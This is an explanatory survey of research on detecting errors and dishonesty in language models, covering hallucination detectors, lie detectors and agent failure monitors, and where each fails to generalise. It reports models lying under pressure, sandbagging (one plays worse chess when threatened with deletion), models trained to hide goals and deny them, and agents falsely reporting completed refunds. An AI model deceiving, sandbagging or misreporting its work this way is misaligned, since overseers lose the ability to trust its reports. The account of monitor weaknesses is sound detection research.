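Many assistants answer from documents supplied with the question, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. RAGTruth is a widely used dataset of human-labelled errors in such answers. It has 17,790 responses from six models to three kinds of task: answering everyday questions from web passages, summarising news, and describing a business from structured data such as its address and opening hours (data-to-text).

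Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, examined why detectors did well on it. One was SAPLMA, a classifier that Azaria and Mitchell trained on a model's activations in 2023. Another was ReDeEP (Sun and colleagues, 2025), which had the best reported results. ReDeEP combines a measure of how much certain parts of the network attend to the supplied documents with a measure of how much the feed-forward layers, which are thought to hold facts from training, change the network's prediction. It is based on the idea that a hallucinating model makes less use of the documents and more use of what it learned in training.

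For Llama-2 7B, annotators found hallucinations in 86% of the data-to-text responses, 52% of the answers to questions and 46% of the summaries. Dubanowska and colleagues therefore tried a rule that uses only the task, predicting a hallucination for every data-to-text response and none for the rest. Its AUROC on the test set was 0.712, compared with 0.733 for the version of ReDeEP that scores individual tokens, 0.746 for the version that scores longer chunks, and 0.704 for SAPLMA.

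The precision and recall figures in the paper imply that the test set contains 150 responses per task, with the following mix:

| Task | Hallucinated | Sound | AUROC of ReDeEP (token) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-to-text | 123 | 27 | 0.395 |
| Question answering | 52 | 98 | 0.636 |
| Summarisation | 51 | 99 | 0.577 |
| All | 226 | 224 | 0.732 |

For a rule that gives only two scores, AUROC equals (1 + r − φ)/2, where r is recall and φ is the false-positive rate. Here r = 123/226 = 54.4% and φ = 27/224 = 12.1%, so the AUROC is 0.712. Within any one task, the rule gives every response the same score, so its AUROC there is 0.5.

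ReDeEP's overall AUROC is higher than its AUROC on any single task because the overall figure compares every hallucinated response with every sound one, and 73% of those pairs consist of responses to different tasks. Calculations from the table show that ReDeEP ranks about 55% of same-task pairs and about 80% of mixed pairs correctly, while the task rule gets 50% and 79%. Almost all of ReDeEP's apparent skill therefore comes from comparisons where recognising the task is enough. Among data-to-text responses alone, its AUROC is 0.395, which means it tends to rank sound responses as more suspicious than hallucinated ones. The formula max(AUROC, 1 − AUROC) would have hidden this by turning 0.395 into 0.605.

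Any detector that uses activations could exploit the same shortcut. The data-to-text prompts contain JSON, which is full of braces and quotation marks, and a linear probe on Llama-2 7B's last layer separated them perfectly from the other prompts. This shows that the information is available, but not that a given detector relies on it. The problem arose when later researchers merged the tasks into one score, whereas the paper that introduced the dataset reported results by task.

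### From RAGTruth to SQuAD and back

Removing the shortcut does not by itself show how the detectors do on new data. Dubanowska and colleagues tested this with SQuAD, in which a model answers questions about Wikipedia passages. These are the AUROCs for Llama-2 7B:

| Detector | Within RAGTruth | Within SQuAD | RAGTruth to SQuAD | SQuAD to RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.795 | 0.686 | 0.514 | 0.448 |
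| Random forest on activations | 0.699 | 0.658 | 0.503 | 0.484 |
| Classifier on sparse-autoencoder features | 0.711 | 0.668 | 0.485 | 0.500 |
| SAPLMA (their own run) | 0.749 | – | 0.552 | – |

A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites activations as a large set of features, few of them active at once, in the hope that each has a recognisable meaning. Using one brought no advantage here. A linear probe moved between the three tasks in RAGTruth had AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.56, so changing the task, even within one dataset, left it close to guessing.

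These datasets differ in more than their text. Human annotators marked unsupported passages in RAGTruth's responses, many of which are long, while a language model labelled the SQuAD answers by comparing them with reference answers. A probe that had learned to find small embellishments in a restaurant description would have few to find in SQuAD. The linear probes also took their activations from the last token of the response, which Orgad and colleagues had found to be a weaker position than the exact answer. Without the task shortcut, the linear probe had little skill to carry over, scoring only 0.64 to 0.69 within single RAGTruth tasks. Dubanowska and colleagues say that no method they know of achieves transfer, but they do not claim it is impossible, and they say that narrower definitions of hallucination might do better.

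Based on these results, Dubanowska and colleagues recommend comparing a detector with a simple linear probe and with a naive rule based on features of the training set, such as the task. They also recommend training or tuning it on one dataset and testing it on another. This applies even to detectors without trained weights, such as ReDeEP, which still has settings to tune. With Llama-3 8B, ReDeEP's AUROC on the Dolly dataset was 0.62 with settings tuned on Dolly and 0.50 with settings tuned on RAGTruth. They say a detector of truth should also give logically consistent results, citing earlier work in which negating the test sentences reduced SAPLMA's accuracy to chance. Finally, a detector should identify which part of a response is wrong. This makes it harder to succeed by recognising the kind of prompt.

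### Probes for made-up names, dates and citations

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, chose a narrow target and had much better results. They trained probes to detect fabricated entities, such as people, dates, court cases and citations that do not exist or do not belong where the model put them. To make training data, they prompted models for long, detailed answers and had Claude 4 Sonnet check each entity by searching the web. They labeled every token of an unsupported entity as a failure. The probe scores each token as the model writes it, and an entity's score is the highest among its tokens. One version of the probe is purely linear, and the other also trains LoRA adapters, which are small additions to the model's weights.

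The probes were trained on general factual questions and some trivia, then tested on HealthBench, a set of medical prompts they had not seen. For Llama-3.3-70B, the linear probe had an AUROC of 0.873 and the LoRA version 0.906, both about the same as on new questions like those in training. The best of three baselines based on the model's uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.647. Both probes therefore beat the uncertainty baselines on a new kind of data, which most of Orgad and colleagues' probes failed to do.

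Results on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, are more mixed. The linear probe for the 70-billion-parameter model scored 0.864, against 0.793 for the best baseline. For Llama-3.1-8B it scored 0.845, slightly below the 0.852 of semantic entropy, a baseline that samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ. The LoRA version reached 0.885. Obeso and colleagues suggest that the probes learned a broader signal of correctness than they were trained to detect. Because the solutions contain no entities to score, the researchers used the score of the highest-scoring token in each solution. A long solution has more chances of a high score than a short one, so if wrong solutions tend to be longer, length alone would explain part of the probes' performance.

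Answer length also mattered in a direct comparison of training data. Probes trained on long answers came within 0.05 AUROC of trivia-trained probes on trivia questions. But probes trained on short trivia answers stayed about 0.10 behind those trained on long answers when tested on long answers, however many examples they had. This limits the use of trivia, which is easy to label, as training data for monitoring long reports.

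The most surprising result is that probes worked almost as well on text from models other than the one they were trained on. Obeso and colleagues trained LoRA probes on five models from four families and tested each on text from the other four models. AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of the same-model figure. This can work because the network the probe was trained on processes the other model's text, and the probe uses that network's activations. Whether the text is correct does not depend on which model wrote it, so an invented court case is an error in an answer from either Llama or Mistral. A later section covers applying a probe to the activations of a different network. The method used here requires an extra pass through the detector's own network and is limited by what that network knows. All the probes did worse on text from larger models, perhaps because those models state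 true facts that a smaller network never learned.

These figures are uncertain because the labels contain errors. A human agreed with Claude's labels in 84% of 50 cases, and in a test with planted errors, the labelling system found 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. The same system labelled the training data and the medical test data, so a probe could score higher by reproducing its mistakes. Even if the figures are accurate, the best probes find only about 70% of hallucinated entities in long answers at a false-positive rate of 10%, which Obeso and colleagues consider insufficient for production.

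### Checkers that see the source document

A probe can compare a statement only with what its network has stored. Other detectors also receive the source document, so they can learn to check the text against it. In *InFi-Check*, Bai, Si and colleagues (2026) trained such a detector on artificial errors. A language model wrote faithful claims about news and encyclopedia articles, then planted one error at a time from a list of types, such as swapping two people, turning a forecast into a fact or reversing cause and effect. From 15,660 examples, the detector learned to quote the relevant evidence, name the type of error, and explain and correct it.

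The training raised Qwen3-8B's average F1 from 72.5% to 83.7% on six outside benchmarks, which include answers to search queries and summaries of meetings. (This F1 is the mean of separate scores for sound and faulty claims.) GPT-5, prompted without such training, scored 85.9%. The gain was 23.5 points on one set of search answers but 2.7 on summaries of media interviews. Still, fine-tuning on one collection of errors clearly helped on others, and it helped more than fine-tuning did for most comparable checkers.

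Bai and colleagues also tested whether their checker had only learned patterns specific to the models that planted the errors. When DeepSeek-V3.2 planted a new set, the checker's accuracy, averaged over the six error types and error-free claims, fell from 92.3% to 81.5%. The drop may partly reflect dependence on the original models, but the new errors were probably also harder in general, since o3, a general model without this training, fell from about 60% to 45.3%. In another test, they trained a checker on the same examples, labeled only as hallucinated or not instead of by error type. That checker did considerably worse on the outside benchmarks. Having to name the error and locate the evidence may make a checker less likely to rely on shortcuts, which would fit with Dubanowska and colleagues' advice to make detectors point to the faulty passage.

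*HalluPeer* (Lin, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on both planted and real errors in peer reviews, which are researchers' assessments of papers submitted to a conference. A human or machine reviewer may, for example, complain that an experiment is missing when it is in the paper. To plant errors, the team had a language model insert false statements about the papers into human reviews from two machine-learning conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS. Detectors fine-tuned on reviews from one conference did nearly as well on the other, and changing the model that inserted the errors shifted F1 by only 0.01 to 0.02 on average.

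For the test on real errors, two experts read 1,161 unaltered NeurIPS reviews and found 20 (1.7%) that made false claims about the paper under review. The detectors had trained only on planted errors in ICLR reviews.

| Detector | Errors found (of 20) | False alarms (of 1,141) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned | 20 | 252 (22.1%) | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B, prompted | 19 | 337 (29.5%) | 5% |
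| GPT-OSS-120B, prompted | 20 | 376 (33.0%) | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, prompted | 17 | 3 (0.3%) | 85% |

The fine-tuned detector found all 20 errors, so its training on artificial errors did carry over to real ones. The improvement over the same model without fine-tuning was modest, with one more error found and 85 fewer false alarms. Recall is also uncertain with so few cases, because a detector that finds 85% of errors would still find all 20 about 4% of the time. The data do establish that the fine-tuned detector raises more false alarms than Claude. An editor using it would have to check 272 reviews to find 20 errors, while 17 of Claude's 20 flags were correct. Lin and colleagues propose using the fine-tuned detector as a first filter and having a human or a stronger model judge what it flags.

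Real reviews seem to have raised the false-positive rate. It was 22.1% here, while the ICLR-trained detector's precision and recall on planted errors in NeurIPS reviews imply a rate of about 13%. One likely cause is that the team planted training errors only in reviews that agreed with the conference's final assessment of the paper, so the detector was trained on few of the more unusual reviews that people write. In a separate check of 200 flagged passages, only 11 were genuine errors. Some of the false alarms came from reviewers who had quoted an exaggerated claim from the paper to criticise it.

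In these successes, the topic, writer or conference changed, but the question put to the detector stayed the same. Obeso and colleagues' probes always checked whether an entity was made up, and the document checkers tested whether a source supported a sentence. In Orgad and colleagues' experiments, changing the dataset could change the question from one about recalled facts to one about arithmetic or the mood of a film review. Keeping the question the same doesn't guarantee success, though. Lin and colleagues also tried four ready-made checkers, all built to compare a text with its source, and these were barely better than chance on whole reviews. They worked from excerpts that a keyword search had picked out of the paper, so missing evidence may explain part of the failure, but technical papers also differ greatly from the everyday text on which such checkers are trained.

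### Different errors leave different traces

If models go wrong in several ways, a detector may catch one kind of error and miss another even within a single dataset. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, looked for such differences in 12 models on four sets of factual questions. They blocked the flow of information from the key words of the question to everything after them, and checked whether a trained probe's prediction flipped. They call cases where it flipped question-anchored and cases where it stayed the same answer-anchored.

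Sorting cases by whether the verdict flips will always produce two groups, so other tests give better evidence that the groups differ. When Luo and colleagues removed the question and gave the model only its own answer, the probe's scores changed greatly in the question-anchored group and hardly at all in the answer-anchored group. Replacing the subject of the question with a different one had a similarly unequal effect. Question-anchored cases also tend to involve well-known people and places, and the model usually answers them correctly. Answer-anchored cases tend to involve obscure ones, and for these the probe seems to respond to something about the answer itself, perhaps the way a guess is worded.

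This suggests one way transfer could fail. A probe trained mostly on famous subjects would rely on the connection between question and answer, which would be less informative on a dataset full of obscure subjects because the failure mix would be different. Luo and colleagues did not test this directly, but they did show that separate probes for the two groups, weighted by a third classifier, work better than a single probe for both. With this setup, AUROC for Llama-3-8B rose from 0.702 to 0.746 on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and from 0.887 to 0.921 on PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects.

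*When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) instead divides errors by cause. The model may lack the fact, it may have learned something false, a misleading phrase in the question may divert it from a fact it has learned, or its reasoning may be so unstable that its answer changes between attempts. Each cause should favour a different detector. For example, repeated sampling exposes unstable answers but misses a false belief that the model repeats every time, which outside evidence is better at catching.

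Their own detector targets errors caused by misleading phrases. In one example, the model has to choose between Eric Clapton and Rod Stewart, given that the musician recorded for Warner Bros. and was not associated with the All-Stars. Stewart is right, but the model picks Clapton, possibly because it strongly associates him with the record label. The detector removes the phrase that most influenced the choice and measures how the model's preferences change. If the model was wrong, it often shifts to the correct answer, whereas if it was right, it more often becomes undecided. A classifier trained on these changes for questions about scientists had an AUROC of 0.931 on athletes, musicians and buildings, with no further adjustment. SAPLMA scored 0.612 in the same test, only slightly below its already low 0.657 on the scientists. The new questions also offered two candidate answers, so this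 test again changed the topic but not the task.

The causes of errors explain the detectors' results better on some datasets than on others. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Tong and colleagues attribute 41% of errors to missing knowledge or unstable reasoning. A detector based on activations (AUROC 0.806) and one based on repeated sampling (0.790) both beat phrase removal (0.747) there, which fits the theory. Combining phrase removal with another type of detector raised AUROC to 0.821, only slightly above the best single detector. The theory fits TriviaQA less well. Tong and colleagues attribute only 11% of its errors to misleading phrases, yet phrase removal has its best result there (0.949), well ahead of a checker with outside evidence (0.823). They caution that they assigned causes by different rules in each dataset, so the percentages are not strictly comparable.

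## Lie detectors tested on kinds of lie they had not seen

A model lies only when it states something it believes to be false, whereas a hallucination can be an honest mistake. Labelling a statement as a lie therefore requires knowing what the monitored model believes, which can't be looked up in a database or source document. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026), a study on Anthropic's alignment blog, trained detectors on some kinds of lie and tested them on others.

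### Telling a lie from a mistake

Their method builds on *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which separates honesty (saying what you believe) from accuracy (believing what is true). Scale Labs describes each MASK example as a proposition with a known answer, a prompt that gives the model a reason to lie, and three neutral prompts that bring out its belief. Hopkins and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Ask the question neutrally and record the answer as the model's belief.
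2. Ask again under pressure, such as a threat or an assigned role.
3. If the second answer contradicts the first, count it as a candidate lie. A follow-up such as "Are you sure?" tests whether the model sticks to it.
4. Have GPT-5 review the candidates, with the correct answer and other background information to hand.

A model that gives the same wrong answer both times is mistaken rather than lying. In one chess example, a model described as a strong player finds the right move. When it is told that it will be shut down and deleted if its rating rises too high, it picks a worse move and defends it when challenged. The method assumes that the model still holds its belief from step 1 in step 2, which is not always clear.

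### Twelve settings and one yes-or-no question

Hopkins and colleagues built 12 settings and collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families. The main kinds are:

| Kind of lie | How the setting produces it |
|---|---|
| Factual | The model has a role that gives it a reason to deny a fact it otherwise states correctly |
| Sandbagging | The model denies an ability or does badly on purpose |
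| Unfaithful explanation | Examples teach the model that a starred option is correct; it picks a wrong starred option and justifies it without mentioning the star |
| Roleplay | The model continues a conspiracy essay or covers up the reason for a product recall |
| Sycophancy | The model drops its stated view to agree with the user |
| Self-sycophancy | The model judges a message differently when the prompt presents it as the model's own |

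They also used debates in which the system prompt tells the model to lie, and existing datasets of lies from other sources.

Every model lied in more than 76% of sandbagging cases but in under about 32% of sycophancy cases. A detector could therefore have scored well just by recognising which setting an example came from, as detectors did on RAGTruth. To prevent this, the researchers balanced the data so that half the examples were lies.

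They then fine-tuned Gemma-3 models with LoRA on about 5,000 examples per group of lies. Each model read a transcript that ended in a question such as "Did you lie?" and answered with one token, A for yes or B for no. They trained on half the kinds of lie and tested on the other half.

| Detector | Lies tested | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 before fine-tuning | kinds used in training | 0.60 |
| Gemma-3 after fine-tuning | kinds used in training | 0.95 |
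| Gemma-3 after fine-tuning | held-out kinds | 0.70–0.75 |
| Gemma-3-27B, prompted only | varies with kind and prompt | 0.46–0.80 |
| Qwen3-235B, prompted only | – | 0.98–0.99 |

Hopkins and colleagues report that the fine-tuned detector barely beat the prompted one on the held-out kinds of lie. The apparent gain of at least 0.10 between the first and third rows is misleading because the 0.60 comes from the kinds of lie used in training, so it is the wrong baseline for the held-out kinds. The comparison with Qwen3-235B is looser, since Qwen appears to have judged its own transcripts rather than Gemma's. Hopkins and colleagues also tried fine-tuning larger models such as Qwen3-235B, but the results were inconclusive, partly because the prompted scores left little room for improvement.

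Neither more training nor combining more datasets closed the gap, although a later section describes a monitor that benefited from training on related tasks. Most of the improvement came in the first 50 training steps (400 examples). A detector that reaches a high score that quickly has probably learned an easy feature of the setting.

### Which lies transferred

Detectors trained on one form of sycophancy worked reasonably well on others. A detector trained on lies that denied the ability to do ASCII tasks (tasks built from plain keyboard characters) worked well on sandbagging in chess. But detectors trained on other kinds of lie almost never caught sandbagging, and training on factual lies did not help with roleplay. Hopkins and colleagues conclude that surface similarity predicted transfer better than their categories of lie did.

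They reached this conclusion by looking over the results, not by measuring similarity in advance. The chess result could also mean that the detector learned something real about models hiding an ability, since both the ASCII and chess tasks involve that kind of lie. But the chess prompts also contain a board drawn in text characters, so this pair of tasks cannot show which explanation is right.

Other experiments offer better evidence that form matters. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025) found that probes carried over between short conversations ending in a lie, but poorly to longer ones where the lie came earlier. Adding a fixed phrase to the end of every conversation improved transfer significantly, though the lies stayed the same. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues found that their sandbagging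 detector had taken a cruder shortcut by learning which model wrote each text. Its recall was 89% on a mixture of texts from different models, but 2% when they controlled for the model.

Lie detectors can also transfer when the task stays much the same. In *Rift* (2026), probes transferred between lies told while playing a role and lies told in a bluffing game, with a mean AUROC of 0.873 within one model family. The researchers prompted the model to deceive in both settings.

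In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested probes on ten deception datasets, some from MASK. Probes trained on the dataset they were tested on had AUROCs of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The best single probe for all ten had an average AUROC of 0.721, close to the held-out scores of Hopkins and colleagues. Choosing the best of 23 narrower probes for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, but this choice used the test results, so an operator might not get the same gain.

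### Liars' Bench and lies the model did not write

*Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) had already found that lie detectors transfer poorly. It covers six scenarios, in some of which researchers prompted models to lie and in others trained them to. In many settings, existing detectors had a balanced accuracy near 0.5, which is what guessing gives. (Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of honest cases that the detector lets through.)

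One suspected cause was that researchers had trained such detectors on "off-policy" lies, which the monitored model had not produced itself. A model may process a false sentence someone else wrote differently from one it chooses to write. Hopkins and colleagues tested this, mainly by training each detector on lies the monitored model had produced. Transfer still failed, so off-policy training data cannot be the whole explanation. They did not repeat the experiment with matched off-policy lies, so training on the model's own lies may still have helped somewhat.

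*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, provides a second test. The researchers trained 13 versions of two Qwen models to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender or a habit of inventing citations. The models mention the secret in their written reasoning but deny it in their replies. The researchers then trained detectors separately for each model on simpler falsehoods and tested them on these denials.

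| Detector | Prompted lies: balanced accuracy / AUROC | Trained lies: balanced accuracy / AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on given sentences | 0.85 / 0.91 | 0.52 / 0.75 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 / 0.87 | 0.65 / 0.75 |
| Classifier on answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 / 0.93 | 0.50 / 0.62 |

The second probe, which was trained on lies the model itself had produced, kept more of its balanced accuracy than the other detectors but still declined. To find out why, Cooney and colleagues prompted an ordinary model to keep the gender secret instead of fine-tuning it to. The second probe's balanced accuracy recovered to 0.85, so the fine-tuning had probably caused its decline. The other two detectors stayed near 0.5, so they could not detect this kind of lie even without the fine-tuning.

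The first probe's balanced accuracy fell to 0.52 but its AUROC fell only to 0.75, so part of the failure comes from the threshold, and recalibration could recover some of the loss. Thresholds can also fail in the other direction, by wrongly flagging many honest responses. Adam-Day, Cundy and Gleave, in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, used a lie detector during training to send suspicious responses to trusted reviewers, and found that this could happen when the detector's training data differed from the later data.

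### Three explanations for the failure

Hopkins and colleagues first suggest that a model may have no access to the cause of its own answer. In the star setting, the star may determine the choice while the model composes its explanation from the content of the question. If these processes do not share information, the model cannot report whether it lied. In support, they note that models detected lies better when asked about "the AI in this conversation" than about themselves. However, this difference could also arise because a model playing a role stays in character when addressed as "you".

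Limited self-knowledge is a problem in some models. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) trained models to admit hidden objectives and notes that this works only if the model can put its objective into words. Cooney and colleagues asked an ordinary Llama-3.3-70B about four secret habits it had not been trained to have. It falsely confessed in 17.5–20% of cases, compared with 0–2.5% for two Qwen models.

Still, this explanation best fits lies that a detector cannot learn even with training, such as some unfaithful explanations and some forms of sycophancy. Fine-tuned detectors did well on sandbagging when their training included it, so their failure to catch it after training on other lies needs another explanation.

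The second suggestion is that some responses labelled as lies are reflexes. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, compare such behaviour to a stick insect, which fools predators without planning to. They propose changing what the listener appears to believe and checking whether the model adapts, as a strategic liar would. Hopkins and colleagues did not run this test on their sycophancy cases. They point instead to the GPT-5 review, in which 46% of the self-sycophancy labels were unstable. This suggests that many of these cases were not clear lies, but it does not show that they were reflexes, because a model that is unsure may give different answers on different attempts.

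The third suggestion is that the pressure prompt changes the model's beliefs. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to persuade the model otherwise. But with MASK prompts, telling Gemini to stop roleplaying almost always made it identify itself as Gemini again. It also wrote stage directions into one reply, as if composing fiction. Conscious roleplay seems likelier than a changed belief in the MASK scenarios that Hopkins and colleagues used. Either would make it less clear which replies count as lies, and could explain why training on factual lies did not help with roleplay. Neither explains poor transfer between settings without a fictional role.

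*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that context matters. The researchers trained a model to steer business customers toward a fictional cloud provider and deny doing so, but to behave normally with free users. With business customers, a probe separated false denials of this goal from true denials of other goals with an AUROC of 0.997. With free users, it flagged only 2% of the model's denials of the same goal. The researchers suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal when talking to free users. The probe could also be missing a lie, and nobody has an independent way to check.

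### How much could wrong labels explain?

The GPT-5 review changed about 25% of all labels. This raises the possibility that the detectors did transfer and that wrong labels hid their success. To see how far this could go, suppose that a share ρ₁ of the cases labelled "lie" are honest and a share ρ₀ of those labelled "honest" are lies. If the errors are random within each class, a detector with a true AUROC of A will appear to have

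measured AUROC = ½ + (1 − ρ₁ − ρ₀)(A − ½).

With 25% errors in each class, even a perfect detector would score only 0.75, the top of the range that Hopkins and colleagues found on held-out lies. But the same errors would also limit scores on familiar lies, and the fine-tuned detectors reached 0.95 there, which the formula allows only if ρ₁ and ρ₀ add up to 10% or less. Detectors trained on one kind of lie at a time also did very well on most of the kinds they had trained on, so random errors cannot simply have been concentrated in the test data. The 25% also refers to labels that the review changed, not to errors that remained.

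Random errors in the training labels would not necessarily teach a detector the wrong rule. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) cites a proof that training to maximise AUROC has the same ideal solution whether the labels are clean or randomly corrupted. With a finite dataset, corrupted labels may still produce a worse detector.

Label errors that follow a pattern do more harm because a detector can learn them. The original sycophancy labels counted any change of answer toward the user's view as sycophantic, including changes that happened by chance. A detector trained on these labels can score well by checking whether the model agrees with the user, but that rule is useless for chess. If it does this, its high score on familiar lies partly reflects the rule rather than an ability to recognise lies, and its poor transfer is weak evidence about whether a detector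 could learn to recognise lies from better examples.

Some of these errors probably survived the review. GPT-5 agreed with a human annotator on 53 of 65 examples, including 9 of 10 for sandbagging, 8 of 10 for factual lies and 6 of 10 for games. If the human was right and the remaining errors were random and equally common in both classes, no detector could have scored much above 0.82. The actual score of 0.95 suggests that the detectors learned some of GPT-5's mistakes, although 65 examples from one annotator are weak evidence.

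Sandbagging is the strongest evidence against label noise as a full explanation for the poor transfer. Its labels appear to be fairly reliable, yet detectors trained on other lies did worst on it. Bad labels in the other settings could still have taught those detectors the wrong features. Comparing how well the same detectors transfer when trained on the original labels and on the reviewed ones would help settle this.

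Liars' Bench has a similar problem in at least one scenario, in which a model answers multiple-choice questions about dangerous topics and a wrong answer under pressure counts as a lie. Cooney and colleagues had another model check the answer key for the Llama-3.3-70B examples. It disagreed with the key in 13% of the cases labelled honest and 34% of those labelled lies. If the checking model is right in all these cases and the errors are random, a perfect detector would have an AUROC of only about 0.77. Errors on that scale would seriously lower a good detector's score, but would not by themselves reduce it to chance.

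### Better transfer from a larger dataset

Hollinsworth and colleagues avoided much of the labelling problem by training only on falsehoods that can be identified from the transcript. Their dataset has 163,016 conversations of 28 types. In a typical one, the assistant answers a question, the user asks whether the answer was accurate, and the assistant replies "Yes" or "No". That reply can be labelled as a lie or not from the earlier text, without guessing what the model believes. A check with a stronger model estimated that 0.74% of the labels were wrong.

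Almost all these lies were off-policy, but probes trained on them did well on several new kinds of lie. They separated false from truthful answers about politically sensitive topics with an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model tested except the smallest, though the researchers had removed ambiguous answers. AUROC was also above 0.90 on five of eight models trained to hide a goal (seven of the eight came from Cooney and colleagues). The lowest score, 0.63, was for a model that secretly underperforms in mathematics. It rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of that behaviour, which suggests that the score had been low because the model had limited access to its own habit.

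Together with the study by Hopkins and colleagues, this suggests that the origin of the lies is a minor factor, since transfer could fail with on-policy lies and succeed with off-policy ones. Cleaner labels may have helped, but Hollinsworth and colleagues also used activations, larger models and more data. They usually asked the model a similar follow-up question in training and testing, which kept the detector's task more constant.

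Training may also have added less than these scores suggest. On the eight models with hidden goals, the trained probe had a median AUROC of 0.908, slightly below the 0.913 achieved by comparing how strongly each model favoured "Yes" and "No" when asked about its honesty.

Untrained judges also do poorly on some datasets. In a lie-detection contest in July 2026, a prompted Qwen 3.5 9B judge scored about 0.96 on one validation set but 0.53–0.61 on the other. EleutherAI, which competed, found in a retrospective that such judges rely partly on their own knowledge. When a model replied "I don't know" to 120 trivia questions, half of which it could answer, three judges detected the false denials with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76, even though every reply was the same. A judge's own knowledge would not help with a secret that only the monitored model knows. EleutherAI's linear probes were no more dependable,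 since all five it tested ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies on at least one unfamiliar dataset.

The team leading at the close combined a fine-tuned model with extensive prompting and scored about 0.97 on the track that allowed access to the model's internals. That score may partly reflect tuning to the two validation sets, because teams could submit new versions every 30 minutes and see their validation scores.

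## Failure monitors for AI agents across tasks, models and frameworks

An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, calling software tools and reading what they return. Its trajectory is the record of those steps. Advani calls a trajectory a false success if the agent reports that it has finished the job but the system's records show otherwise, as with the $686 refund that was reported but never made. A false report of a refund is easier to label than a lie, because anyone labelling it can check the airline's database for the refund.

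Monitors for agents can use different parts of a trajectory, such as the agent's words, its sequence of actions, its activations or the numbers its tools return. Whether a monitor still works after a change of task, model or framework depends a good deal on which of these it uses.

### Vocabulary across models and domains

Advani searched the final message of each of 1,730 failed trajectories for phrases that claim completion, such as "has been processed", and for phrases that admit failure or hand the customer over to a human. Messages with only the first kind counted as false successes, of which there were 616. Three classifiers then learned to separate these from 8,146 successful trajectories, with the following AUROCs:

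| Test data | Word counts, linear model | Word counts, decision trees | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | 0.913 | 0.940 | 0.933 |
| Model family not in training | 0.904 | 0.913 | 0.895 |
| Tasks not in training | 0.849 | 0.825 | 0.827 |
| Airline to retail and the reverse | 0.696 | 0.665 | 0.660 |

In a further test, classifiers trained on 2024 models in an older version of the benchmark reached at most 0.73 on the current version.

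Performance drops little on a new model family because all eight families use the same tools, follow the same company rules and serve the same simulated customers. Their styles differ, but a failed refund involves much the same words whichever model handles it. Moving from airline to retail changes the tools, the requests and the usual failures. Removing proper names left the linear model at 0.690, so they are not the main problem. With 100 labelled examples per class from the new domain, the linear model reached 0.827, close to its level on new tasks in familiar domains.

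The figure for new model families probably somewhat overstates how well the classifier transfers. The held-out family attempted the same tasks as the other seven, including some that most models fail, so a classifier can do well by recognising tasks that the other families often failed. The drop from 0.94 to 0.83 on new tasks suggests that such recognition helps. If an operator changes both the model and the tasks, performance might drop more than either row shows.

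Every failure Advani selected contains a false claim of completion, whereas a successful conversation may end with a simple goodbye. A classifier could also raise its score, then, by detecting the claim without detecting that it is false. Training on everything except the final message still gave an AUROC of 0.924, so this is probably not the main explanation. But that test apparently used a random split, which could have let the classifier recognise tasks from training.

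Advani repeated the study on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated email, shopping and payment apps and record "success" or "fail" in a status field. A classifier that read only the sequence of tool calls separated false successes (failed runs that the agent marked "success") from failures that the agent admitted, with an AUROC of 0.953 on new tasks and 0.856 on new model families. False successes tended to involve many calls that read data and few that changed anything. However, the corpus contains only failures, so an operator could make the same distinction by reading the status field. Finding the false reports among all the runs marked as successful is harder, and a corpus without real successes can't test it.

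Another model plays the customer in customer-service transcripts, so a monitor that reads the text also reads that model's words. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, tested the effect of changing the customer model on an earlier version of the same benchmark. Their monitors use no failure labels and score a run by its distance from successful runs, with one comparing texts and the other comparing activations. When a local open model replaced GPT-4o as the customer, the text monitor's AUROC fell from 0.805 to 0.547, while the activation monitor's went from 0.781 to 0.810. These figures are uncertain because there were few successful runs to compare against, but they suggest that a text monitor can lose its ability to detect failures even when the agent and its tasks stay the same. An airline could face a similar problem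 if its customers began to let their own AI assistants write for them.

### Prompted judges and confident endings

Advani tested five general models as prompted judges, which should not have this problem because they are not trained on airline vocabulary. Each was tried with five prompts, and some were also given the full task specification, which the agent never saw. The best AUROC was 0.640, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the agent's final message removed.

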